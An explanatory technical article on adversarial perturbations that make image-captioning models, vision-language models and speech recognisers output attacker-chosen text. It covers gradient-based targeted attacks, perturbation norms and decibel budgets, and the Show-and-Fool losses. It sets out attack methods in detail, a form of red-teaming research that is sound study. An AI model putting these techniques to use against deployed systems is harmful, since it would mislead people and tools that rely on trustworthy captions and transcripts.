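# Adversarial perturbations in image captioning and speech recognition: how small changes produce attacker-chosen outputs

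## How captioning models and speech recognisers produce text, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes and adds to a machine-learning model's input to alter the model's output. If x is the input and δ (delta) is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Such attacks work on captioning models, which describe a picture in a sentence, and on speech recognisers, which turn a recording into written words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph that a captioning model described as "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road". They altered its pixels so slightly that it looked the same, but the caption became "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, added faint noise to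 speech recordings and made a recogniser transcribe them as entirely different phrases that the researchers had chosen.

### Pictures and recordings as numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image 336 pixels square contains 338,688 numbers. Each number usually has eight bits, which allows 256 levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such an image carries no detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. Attack papers often state the size of a change in steps of 1/255.

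A recording is a list of samples, each the height of the sound wave at one instant. Carlini and Wagner worked at 16,000 samples a second, so a five-second clip has 80,000 samples. Each sample is a signed 16-bit integer, between −32,768 and 32,767. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, resamples all audio to the same rate, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). An attacker who has the file can change each sample separately.

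The encoder condenses the image or audio into a compact numerical summary of what the picture shows or what the speaker said. Speech recognisers usually begin with a fixed calculation. Whisper, for example, measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, and its encoder works on the resulting table, called a spectrogram. In Show and Tell, the captioning model that Chen and colleagues attacked, the encoder is a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns.

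Current systems feed the encoder's output to a large language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, describe the usual layout of a vision-language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection module maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model writes its answer from them and the user's prompt. In the four models they studied, the encoder accounts for only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. Speech recognition has adopted a similar design. According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR joins an audio encoder, which emits 12.5 vectors a second, to a projector and a language model.

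### One token at a time

The decoder is the part that writes the text, and it works in steps. At each step it gives a raw score, the logit, to every token it can output, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a character. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. The system picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the decoder again, until an end marker comes out. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the formula for a single step in Whisper: the probability of the next token depends on all earlier tokens, on the encoder's output and on a few prompt tokens that set the task. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole text y of T tokens:

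P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A change to the image that alters the first few words of a caption also changes the probabilities of the later words. For example, once a caption has begun "A brown teddy", the model is likely to predict "bear" next even if the image provides little evidence for it.

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, is older and has no decoder of this sort. It outputs probabilities for each character 50 times a second. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) uses these probabilities to score a text and does not require specifying which moment matches which letter.

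### Training, and the same calculation turned round

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers that papers write together as θ (theta). Training sets them from examples, such as images with captions or recordings with transcripts. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, trained their model to make the right sentence as probable as possible given the image, and vision-language models still use that objective. In practice the trainer minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability:

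L(θ; x, y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is zero when the model is certain of the right text, and it grows as that text becomes less probable. Its gradient with respect to the weights lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward sweep through the network. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with η as the step size:

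θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ; x, y)

Nothing stops the backward sweep from going on to the input, where it yields a gradient for every pixel or audio sample. An attacker holds θ fixed, replaces the correct text with the text they want, y*, and adjusts the perturbation by steps of size α:

δ ← δ − α ∇_x L(θ; x + δ, y*)

After each step, the attacker trims δ to stay within the budget ε, the largest perturbation they allow themselves, and repeats until the model outputs y* or they reach the step limit. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) write training and targeted attacks as minimising the same loss, over θ in training and over δ in an attack. *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, also presents the attack as a variation on supervised learning. The number of steps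 varies widely, from one in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack to 50 in Zini and colleagues' and 10,000 in Malik and colleagues' targeted tests. An attacker can normally get usable gradients from any network that gradient descent can train, so changes of architecture since 2017 have not removed the problem.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the model's loss on a chosen text and succeeds only if the model outputs that text. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct text instead.

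Making a model produce a wrong description is much easier than making it produce a chosen one. Zini and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted attacks on four open vision-language models, changing each pixel value by up to 5% of its range. The untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description in at least 93% of cases on every model. The targeted attack, which aimed for a description matching a second, randomly drawn image, succeeded in 2% to 41% of cases, and allowing larger pixel changes raised the best rate only to about 47%. These low rates are largely due to the method, which took few steps and used gradients from the encoder alone. Malik and colleagues used gradients from the whole of LLaVA, another open vision-language model, and came close to 100% success for chosen captions, though they changed each pixel value by at most 1.6% or 3.1% of its range. The comparison is rough because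 they used a different model and tested just 25 images with three captions each, but it suggests that more steps and gradients from the whole model close most of the gap between targeted and untargeted success.

Untargeted attacks on speech recognisers can help someone escape keyword search, moderation or audit logging, which takes only an unreliable transcript, as *TransferBreaker* (2026) points out. They also matter to defenders, because a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget can alter the correct transcript would rule out targeted attacks too. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted errors in speech mostly uninteresting, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker.

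In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack they can at most send inputs and read outputs. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an attack that uses no gradients, on a model that recognises single-word commands such as "yes" and "stop". The attack makes many randomly altered copies of a one-second clip, scores each by the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen word, makes new copies from the highest-scoring ones, and repeats this up to 500 times. It succeeded in 87% of attempts.

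Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and use it against another model. If it works on the other model, it has transferred. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) defines this setting strictly for speech recognisers, allowing the attacker no contact with the hidden model while constructing the attack. Usage in the literature is looser than these definitions. Malik and colleagues, for example, apply "black-box" to an attacker who has all the weights and lacks only knowledge of how the defender processes each image before it reaches the model.

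### Why a sentence is a hard target, and what counts as hitting it

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, often of a thousand entries. A captioning model with a 10,000-word vocabulary could in principle output 10⁴⁰ different ten-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. A targeted attack has to make the model output one particular string, so it fails if any word is wrong or out of place.

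Chen and colleagues tested whether existing attacks on classifiers could control captions. They ran two of them on the image network inside Show and Tell, and both made the network output the target label every time. They then fed the altered images to the full captioning model and looked for any word from the target label or its broader categories, so that "food" would count for "broccoli". Only 22.4% of captions contained such a word after the first attack and 34.5% after the second. When they computed the perturbation through the encoder and decoder together, 95.8% of captions matched the chosen sentence word for word, with less distortion. Fooling the classifier therefore does not reliably control the caption. The experiment is weaker evidence that captions are inherently hard to control, because the attack usually worked once it had the right objective. Chen and colleagues also took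 their target captions from sentences the model had produced for other images, so they did not test sentences it was very unlikely to produce.

Two captions can say the same thing in different words, and researchers have not agreed on a single criterion for a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner required the output to match the target exactly, with no misspellings or extra characters. Chen and colleagues also required an exact match when they targeted whole captions, but in another version of their attack the caption only had to contain one, two or three keywords in any order. That version had a success rate of 96% to 97.5%.

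An attack's measured success can depend heavily on what counts as a match. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked DenseCap, a model that captions separate regions of an image, using five target captions on 1,000 images. For three of the five targets, the top-ranked caption matched exactly on more than half of the images. They also used METEOR, a similarity score that gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems, and counted any score above 0.15 as a match. All but 17 of the 5,000 attempts then had at least one match among the five top-ranked captions. Xu and colleagues call exact match over-conservative, and it does penalise harmless paraphrase, but 0.15 looks lenient. In Chen and colleagues' tests of transfer, captions of the original and altered images scored about 0.11 against each other where the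 attack worked best, and two models' captions of the same unaltered image scored 0.30. If both groups computed METEOR the same way, a threshold of 0.15 is close to the score of unrelated captions.

Zini and colleagues use a language model to check whether two descriptions have the same meaning. This handles paraphrases, but any mistakes the model makes will affect the results.

The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. If the correct text is "turn the lights off" and the recogniser outputs "turn the light of", two of four words are wrong and the WER is 50%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. If the correct text is "stop" and the recogniser outputs "start the car now", one substitution and three insertions give a WER of 400%. WER suits untargeted attacks,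 where a higher figure means more damage. For a targeted attack, it is informative only when computed against the attacker's text, and a low figure then indicates success.

### From classifiers to sentences

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a chosen label, and got a leading network of the time to label various photographs "ostrich". Attacks on models that write text followed in 2017. In July, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, garbled a speech recogniser's transcripts, but could make it produce a chosen phrase only if that phrase sounded like the original. They concluded that speech was a much harder target than images. In September, Xu and colleagues attacked DenseCap, which captions regions of an image.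 Chen and colleagues posted their attack on whole-image captions in December and described it as the first on image captioning, which is true only if the DenseCap attack is excluded. Alzantot and colleagues' single-word attack appeared on 2 January 2018, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which removed the restriction to similar-sounding phrases, came out the same month. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a study of defences for speech recognisers, still introduces the subject with Carlini and Wagner's attack and a refinement of it.

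### Sounds built from scratch

Some attacks on voice assistants resemble adversarial perturbations but work differently. *Cocaine Noodles* demonstrated audio that machines interpret as speech but people hear as noise. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) presented commands that devices act on but listeners cannot understand. *DolphinAttack* (2017) carries spoken commands on ultrasound above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear. The microphone's circuits respond non-linearly, which recovers the command at ordinary speech frequencies. The attackers used this method to make Siri start a FaceTime call and to switch a phone to airplane mode.

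None of these attacks starts with a recording that must still sound the same to a listener. A person nearby hears gibberish or nothing, whereas Alzantot and colleagues insist that an adversarial example must sound like the harmless original. One of a few borderline cases is the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which perturbs the features that a speech encoder extracts from a recording, then rebuilds the entire waveform with a vocoder, a program that synthesises sound from such features. It still counts as a perturbation because the attacker wants the listener to hear the original words in good quality.

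## How the size of a perturbation is measured

Chen and colleagues report an average perturbation size of 2.213 for their caption attack, Malik and colleagues limit theirs to 8/255, and Carlini and Wagner report −31 dB. These figures use different measures and scales, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

### Norms for images

A perturbation is a list of n numbers, δ₁ to δₙ, one for every colour value in the image. A norm reduces the list to a single figure. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes:

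‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

For an input with n values, the L2 norm is between 1 and √n times the L∞ norm. It reaches the upper limit when every value changes by the same amount. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) also lists the L0 norm, which is the number of values that change, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

The same norm also gives different values on different brightness scales. Some papers scale brightness from 0 to 255, some from 0 to 1, and others from −1 to 1, so one brightness step is 1, 1/255 or 2/255, respectively. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows eight steps on the 0-to-1 scale but four on the scale from −1 to 1.

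Chen and colleagues reported an average L2 norm of 2.213, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Inception-v3, the image network in the model they attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three color channels, which makes 268,203 values. Dividing 2.213 by the square root of 268,203, about 518, gives a root-mean-square change of 0.0043 per value. A brightness step on this scale is 0.0078, so the change is roughly half a step. Changing only a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, by 16 steps per value, would give almost the same L2 norm but a far larger L∞ norm than an even spread.

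An L∞ budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.063 on Chen and colleagues' scale. If an attack changed every value by the full amount, the L2 norm would be 0.063 × 518, or about 32, which is about 15 times the average L2 norm of their perturbations.

Many attacks stay well below the largest L2 norm that their L∞ budget allows. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks on commercial vision-language models under the same L∞ budget of 16 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They divided the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values to remove the effect of image size. On a 0-to-1 scale, the budget caps this figure at 0.063. An older attack, SSA-CWA, measured 0.060, and their own measured 0.036. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while SSA-CWA succeeded 9% of the time,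 so a larger L2 norm under the same L∞ budget does not imply a stronger attack.

### What rounding does to small changes

An image file stores brightness in whole steps, but most attacks compute fractional changes. Chen and colleagues' formulation, for example, requires only that the altered values stay between −1 and 1. If the original image consists of whole steps, saving the altered image with ordinary rounding erases every change smaller than half a step and rounds most of the others to a full step.

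When the average change is about half a step, rounding affects a large part of the perturbation. If the changes followed a normal distribution with a root-mean-square size of 0.55 steps, rounding would reset about 64% of the values to their originals. This figure is calculated from an assumed distribution and doesn't show how many captions would survive. Rounding matters much less with a budget of eight steps, because it moves a value by at most half a step. An attack that starts from a stored image and always moves in whole steps loses nothing to rounding.

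Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so a perturbation computed over continuous values has to be rounded. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rounded their images after optimising them, and counted an attack on an image classifier as successful only if the rounded image still worked. Rounding rarely mattered for an older attack that changed pixel values by 10% of their range, but it could undo their own much smaller changes. When it did, they repaired the attack by searching nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that rounding helps the attack. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* argues that researchers should measure distance between the whole-number images. This is sounder, because the stored file is what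 a person sees and what the model receives.

Audio has much finer steps than images. If a 16-bit recording peaks at 10,000 steps, a perturbation at −45 dB relative to the recording still peaks at about 56, so rounding to whole steps removes little of it.

### Decibels for audio

Audio papers usually state the size of a perturbation relative to the recording, in decibels. The scale is logarithmic: 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude and 6 dB is close to a factor of two. Carlini and Wagner use relative loudness, which compares the two peaks:

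dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀ (maxᵢ |δᵢ| / maxᵢ |xᵢ|)

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, a study of attacks on Whisper, use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares L2 norms:

SNR = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

The perturbation is in the numerator of relative loudness and the denominator of SNR, so a quieter perturbation has a more negative relative loudness and a higher SNR. Some papers write SNR as 10 log₁₀ of the ratio of squared norms, which equals 20 log₁₀ of the ratio of the norms.

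A relative loudness in decibels converts to a ratio of peaks as 10^(dB/20). Carlini and Wagner's basic method averaged −31 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation whose peak is 2.8% of the recording's peak. Their refined method averaged −38 dB, or 1.3%. When the target text had 50 characters per second of audio, the most DeepSpeech can output, the average was −18 dB, or 12.6%. These percentages are geometric means because the averages were taken in decibels, which are logarithmic. Individual results varied widely, and the 95% interval for the basic method ran from −15 to −45 dB, or 18% to 0.6%.

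The same calculation converts an SNR to a ratio of norms. At 40 dB, the perturbation's norm is 1% of the recording's, and its energy, which is proportional to the square of the norm, is 0.01% of the recording's. At 20 dB, the norm is 10% and the energy 1%.

No fixed formula links relative loudness to SNR, because peaks and norms respond to different things. Take a five-second recording of 80,000 samples with a peak of 10,000 and a root-mean-square level of 1,000. One perturbation changes every sample by 100. Another changes only 800 samples, a twentieth of a second in all, by 1,000 each. The sizes, again calculated, are:

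| Measure | Every sample changed by 100 | 800 samples changed by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm | 100 | 1,000 |
| L2 norm | 28,284 | 28,284 |
| Relative loudness | −40 dB | −20 dB |
| SNR | 20 dB | 20 dB |

If the speech had twice the amplitude and the perturbation were unchanged, both norms would stay the same, but the perturbation's relative loudness would fall by 6 dB and the SNR would rise by 6 dB.

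Researchers can still measure the typical SNR for a given L∞ budget on a particular set of recordings. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, budgets of 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0015 corresponded to average SNRs of 15, 38 and 49 dB. These values would change with louder speech or an attack that used more of its budget.

SNR also depends on how much of the audio it is computed over. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a three-second window of a longer utterance and requires an SNR of 20 dB within that window. In a 12-second utterance of even loudness, the same perturbation would have an SNR of about 26 dB over the whole recording, because the recording has four times the energy of the window.

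### Finding the smallest change or fixing the budget

Some attackers look for the smallest perturbation that works. In Chen and colleagues' version, the attacker minimises a sum of size and loss while keeping the image in its valid range:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, y*)

Here L is the loss on the wanted text y*, and the constant c sets how large a perturbation the attacker will accept to lower that loss. If c is too small, the perturbation stays tiny and the caption does not change. If c is too large, the attack may succeed with more distortion than it needs. Chen and colleagues start at c = 1, multiply it by ten until the attack works, and then refine the value by bisection. Raising c does not guarantee success. In the 4.2% of cases where they never obtained the exact caption, the average L2 norm of the perturbation grew from 1.7 at c = 1 to 23.3 at c = 10,000.

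Minimising the peak directly works badly because the peak depends only on the largest sample, and when that sample shrinks, another becomes the largest. Carlini and Wagner found that the search often oscillated without converging. They instead minimised the L2 norm and the loss together under a cap on relative loudness, lowering the cap after each success until they could no longer find a solution. Olivier and Raj use the same scheme on Whisper, with a cap that starts at an L∞ norm of 0.1 and shrinks by 30% after each success, up to eight times, reaching a minimum of about 0.006.

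Other attackers fix the budget ε in advance and search only inside it:

minimise L(x + δ, y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

After each step, the attack trims δ to fit the budget, either by clipping every value to between −ε and ε for an L∞ budget or by scaling the whole perturbation down for an L2 budget. Olivier and Raj also set some budgets as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which gives each recording x its own L2 limit of ε = ‖x‖₂ × 10^(−SNR/20), so louder or longer recordings get a larger limit at the same SNR.

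In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to generate perturbations. The network outputs an unrestricted number h for each input value, and the perturbation to that value is δ = ε tanh(h). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the size of the perturbation can't exceed the budget ε, so no clipping is needed.

Some attacks search for the smallest change that works on each input, while others fix a budget and measure how often they succeed within it. A full list of the smallest sizes would also give the success rate at any budget, as the share of inputs that need no more than that. An average isn't enough to calculate this rate. The average of 2.213 reported by Chen and colleagues also covers only successful attempts, so a method that failed on difficult images could have a smaller average than one that succeeded on them. Each size is also only the smallest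 that the search found, and a better search might find a smaller one.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. Shahgir and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred to six open vision-language models, aiming for captions that matched a second image. Halving the L∞ budget from 16/255 to 8/255 cut the average success of one attack, PRAFAttack, from 61.6% to 22.5%. An attacker with a smaller budget also needs a different perturbation, because shrinking one made for a larger budget works poorly. When they scaled down or clipped the output of a generator trained at 16/255, at most 5.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 22.1% for a generator trained at 8/255.

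### Typical budgets

Most recent image attacks allow changes of 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), an untargeted attack on models with hidden weights, allows 8. In the table, the conversions are calculated, and "average" means root mean square. Percentages for speech are relative to the same quantity in the original recording.

| Setting | Source and date | Size as published | Converted size |
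|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, known weights | Chen and colleagues, December 2017 | mean L2 of 2.213 | 0.55 steps on average |
| Captioning, known weights | Malik and colleagues, June 2026 | L∞ of 4/255 and 8/255 | at most 4 and 8 steps |
| Captioning, hidden weights | Chen and colleagues, December 2017 | mean L2 of 3.3 to 21.8 | 0.8 to 5.4 steps on average |
| Captioning, hidden weights | Li and colleagues, March 2025 | L∞ of 4, 8 and 16 | at most 4, 8 and 16 steps; 2.6, 5.1 and 9.2 on average in their own attack |
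| Captioning, hidden weights | *Grounding-Driven Attack*, February 2026 | L∞ of 8/255 | at most 8 steps |
| Captioning, hidden weights | Shahgir and colleagues, November 2026 | L∞ of 16/255, also 8/255 | at most 16 steps, also 8 |
| Speech, known weights | Carlini and Wagner, January 2018 | mean of −31 and −38 dB | peak of 2.8% and 1.3% |
| Speech, known weights | Olivier and Raj, 2022 | mean SNR of 26.6 to 41.3 dB, by model | norm of 4.7% to 0.9% |
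| Speech, by transfer | Xie and colleagues, June 2026 | SNR of 20 dB | norm of 10% |

Both speech rows for known weights refer to targeted attacks, whereas Xie and colleagues' attack is untargeted. Olivier and Raj say they count a targeted attack as successful only above 30 dB, yet they report averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the successful attacks on their two largest multilingual models.

Attackers who lack the model's weights generally allow larger perturbations. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, perturbations meant to transfer to a similar captioning model were up to ten times as large as those for the model they had. Recent image work shows a smaller difference, with limits of 4 or 8 steps for known weights and usually 8 or 16 for hidden ones. In speech, Xie and colleagues' transfer budget of 20 dB allows two to twelve times the norm of Olivier and Raj's targeted perturbations. This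 comparison is weak because Xie and colleagues use the same budget on the model they trained against, and their attack has to produce its perturbation before the words are spoken.

SNR can also be calculated for images. For a picture whose root-mean-square brightness is half the full range, changing every value by 16 steps gives an SNR of about 18 dB, and Chen and colleagues' average change of 0.55 steps gives about 47 dB. The image and speech budgets are therefore in a similar range, but an equal SNR does not mean that a picture and a recording will seem equally clean.

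### What the numbers leave out

None of these measures reflects where a change is made. Shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels leaves its L∞ and L2 norms unchanged, although noise in a clear sky may stand out more than the same noise in foliage. *Grounding-Driven Attack* varies the budget from pixel to pixel, which a single L∞ figure does not show. In Li and colleagues' comparison, several attacks shared a budget of 16 steps, but the researchers describe one, AnyAttack, as leaving a template-like pattern that is easy to notice. This is their own judgement, made while presenting a competing method, rather than the result of a test with viewers.

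A perturbation can have a large norm without being visible. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but may change the values along every sharp edge by most of the brightness range.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that relative loudness may be an imperfect measure of distortion. Xie and colleagues choose signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead of a norm limit. They argue that norm limits predict audibility poorly because the ear responds to energy, not to the size of individual samples. SNR adjusts for how loud the recording is, but for any given recording, a minimum SNR is equivalent to a limit on the L2 norm. It also treats a hiss under a loud vowel the same as an identical hiss in a pause, although the hiss is easier to hear in the pause.

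## Making a captioning model write a chosen caption

Chen and colleagues' 2017 caption attack, Show-and-Fool, minimises the sum given earlier, ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, y*), where y* is the target caption. The formula does not specify how to keep the pixels within their valid range or how to define L so that a low value means the model writes y* word for word.

### Keeping pixels in range

Pixel values on Chen and colleagues' scale run from −1 to 1, and a gradient step can push a bright pixel past 1. Many later attacks simply clip such values. Show-and-Fool changes the variable instead. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, and arctanh reverses it. The attack adjusts an unrestricted number w for each pixel value and sets

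x + δ = tanh(arctanh(x) + w)

The image is unchanged at w = 0, and no value of w can take a pixel out of range. The same change in w has less effect near the ends of the scale. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 moves a mid-grey value from 0 to 0.0997, but a bright value of 0.9 only to 0.917. Because 1 and −1 have no finite arctanh, the software has to shrink the image's range very slightly first. Shahgir and colleagues' generator uses tanh to cap the perturbation itself, whereas here tanh caps only the finished pixel and the ‖δ‖₂² term keeps the perturbation small.

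For each image, the attack tries five values of c, using the tenfold increases and bisection described earlier. Each try runs 1,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. On one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, each try took about 38 seconds, so the whole search took about three minutes per image.

### Feeding the decoder the target caption

A captioning model's decoder normally receives the words it has already written. Early in the attack, these words still belong to the true caption, and the probability of "bear" after "A red stop" is of little use for producing "A brown teddy bear". Show-and-Fool therefore feeds the decoder the target caption instead. At each step, the loss then measures how close the model is to choosing the next target word, such as "bear" after "A brown teddy".

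Researchers call this teacher forcing, and attacks on current models rely on it too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Hijacking*, a study of vision-language models, that computing exact gradients through a model's word-by-word writing would take a lot of computation, because each word depends on the one before. With the target text as input, a language model can score every position in one pass.

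The shortcut still leads to the right caption if the decoder always picks the word with the highest logit. When each target word has the highest logit given the target words before it, the decoder writes the first target word, which makes the second one the top choice, and so on to the end. A decoder that ranks several candidate captions by total probability could still choose a different one. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a success only when the model, run normally on the altered image, produced exactly the target caption.

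### Two losses and a worked example

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of L. One is the negative log-probability of the target caption, the same loss that trains the model. The other works directly on the logits. Writing zₜ(k) for the logit of word k at position t, it is

L = Σₜ max{ −κ, maxₖ≠y*ₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(y*ₜ) }

The difference inside the braces is the highest logit among the other words minus the logit of the wanted word. It is positive when another word has a higher logit than the wanted word and negative when the wanted word has the highest. The outer maximum keeps the term from falling below −κ, so increasing the wanted word's lead beyond κ does not reduce the term further.

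In this example, the vocabulary has four words, the wanted word at some position is "bear", and κ = 1, the value Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments. The logits below are invented.

| Stage of the attack | "sign" | "bear" | "dog" | "bed" | Probability of "bear" | Log-probability loss | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 2.19 | 2 |
| "bear" just ahead | 3 | 3.4 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 0.58 | −0.4 |
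| "bear" well ahead | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 79% | 0.23 | −1 |

In the middle row, "bear" would already win, but its lead of 0.4 is below κ, so a larger lead would still lower the logit loss. In the last row, the lead is 1.5 and the loss has reached its floor, so "bear" no longer contributes any gradient. The remaining steps raise words that still trail and shrink δ. The log-probability loss has no such floor, because its slope with respect to the logit of "bear" is the word's probability minus 1. This slope goes from −0.89 to −0.44 to −0.21 over the three rows but never reaches zero.

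Chen and colleagues recommend the logit loss for testing captioning models in general, because the softmax has almost no slope when a probability is close to 0 or 1, and some defences deliberately drive probabilities there. This is true of the probability itself, but taking the logarithm largely cancels the effect for an improbable word, leaving the log-probability loss with a slope close to −1. That loss fails mainly if the software rounds the probability to zero before taking the logarithm. On the undefended model, the choice of loss made little difference. The logit loss produced the exact caption in 95.8% of cases and the log-probability loss in 95.4%. The log-probability loss needed somewhat smaller perturbations, with an average L2 norm of 1.86 against 2.21.

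### Keywords in any order

An attacker may only need certain words to appear somewhere in the caption. For each keyword K, Show-and-Fool works out at every position how far K trails the best other word, and keeps only the smallest of these gaps:

L = Σ_K minₜ max{ −κ, maxₖ≠K zₜ(k) − zₜ(K) }

Because of the minimum, the attack raises each keyword only at the position where it is closest to winning.

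This version has no complete target caption to feed the decoder, so it begins with the model's caption of the original image. Every five steps, it runs the model on the altered image and uses the new caption as the decoder's input, so the sentence gradually changes around the keywords.

The attack can push two keywords toward the same position. Suppose "dog" has the highest logit at the second position, 6, and "cat" has 5.8, while at the fifth position "cat" is 3 below the highest logit. The smallest gap for "cat" is 0.2, at the second position, so the attack would keep raising its logit there. But only one word can occupy that position, so the loss could become very small without the caption ever containing both. Chen and colleagues added a gate that replaces the gap with a very large number wherever another keyword already has the highest logit. The smallest gap for "cat" is then 3, at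 the fifth position, and the attack raises its logit there instead.

### Results on Show-and-Tell

Chen and colleagues measured the success rates given earlier, 95.8% for complete captions and 96% to 97.5% for keywords, on 1,000 images drawn at random from the validation set of MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The keywords were nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the model's captions of other images. In one example, the researchers chose the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", and the model captioned a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

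Targeting keywords instead of a complete caption did not always result in a smaller perturbation. The average L2 norm was 1.59 for one keyword, 2.36 for two and 2.63 for three, compared with 2.21 for a complete caption. A complete caption contains the keywords, so targeting them alone cannot be intrinsically harder. The extra distortion probably comes from the search, in which the decoder's input keeps changing.

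Many of the failures came close. With c at 10 or more, the captions of the failed images scored about 0.4 against their targets on METEOR, compared with the 0.30 mentioned earlier for two models' captions of the same unaltered image. The comparison may overstate the attack's success, because Chen and colleagues used the five top-ranked captions of each failed image. When the three-keyword attack failed at the largest c, every caption contained at least one of the keywords, and 59% contained two. Raising c from 100 to 10,000 more than doubled the average norm of the perturbations in these failures, from 13.0 to 29.4, but increased the average number of keywords in the caption only from 1.52 to 1.59.

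### Why fooling the classifier was not enough

Two attacks that fooled only the image network put the target label or a broader category into just 34.5% and 22.4% of captions, even though both used larger perturbations on average than Show-and-Fool. The first could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 38 brightness steps, and its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 15.6. The second, Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers, had an average L2 norm of 2.87.

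The likely reason is that the decoder receives the list of features the image network extracts from a picture, not the label. A classifier's last layer combines these features with one set of weights to score the labels, while the captioning decoder uses different weights to begin a sentence. Many lists of features give the target label the top score, but some of them still lead the decoder to something close to the original caption, and a loss on the caption itself rules those out.

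An attack on the encoder alone can still work. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) targeted the features of another image instead of a label, and this changed what a vision-language model described.

### Sentences the model would not normally write

Chen and colleagues took their targets from the model's own captions because they expected other sentences to fail. They argued that a captioning model trained without passive sentences could not generate one. Their results therefore don't show whether an attacker could make the model write a web address, an instruction to the reader or a false news report.

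In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019; not the team that attacked DenseCap) briefly tested this limit on three captioning models. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the target caption when it was a passive sentence, while the other two stayed in the active voice. All three failed when the target contained an attributive clause. The team also tried an untargeted attack, which only lowers the probability of the original caption, and Show-Attend-and-Tell produced ungrammatical text in both of their examples.

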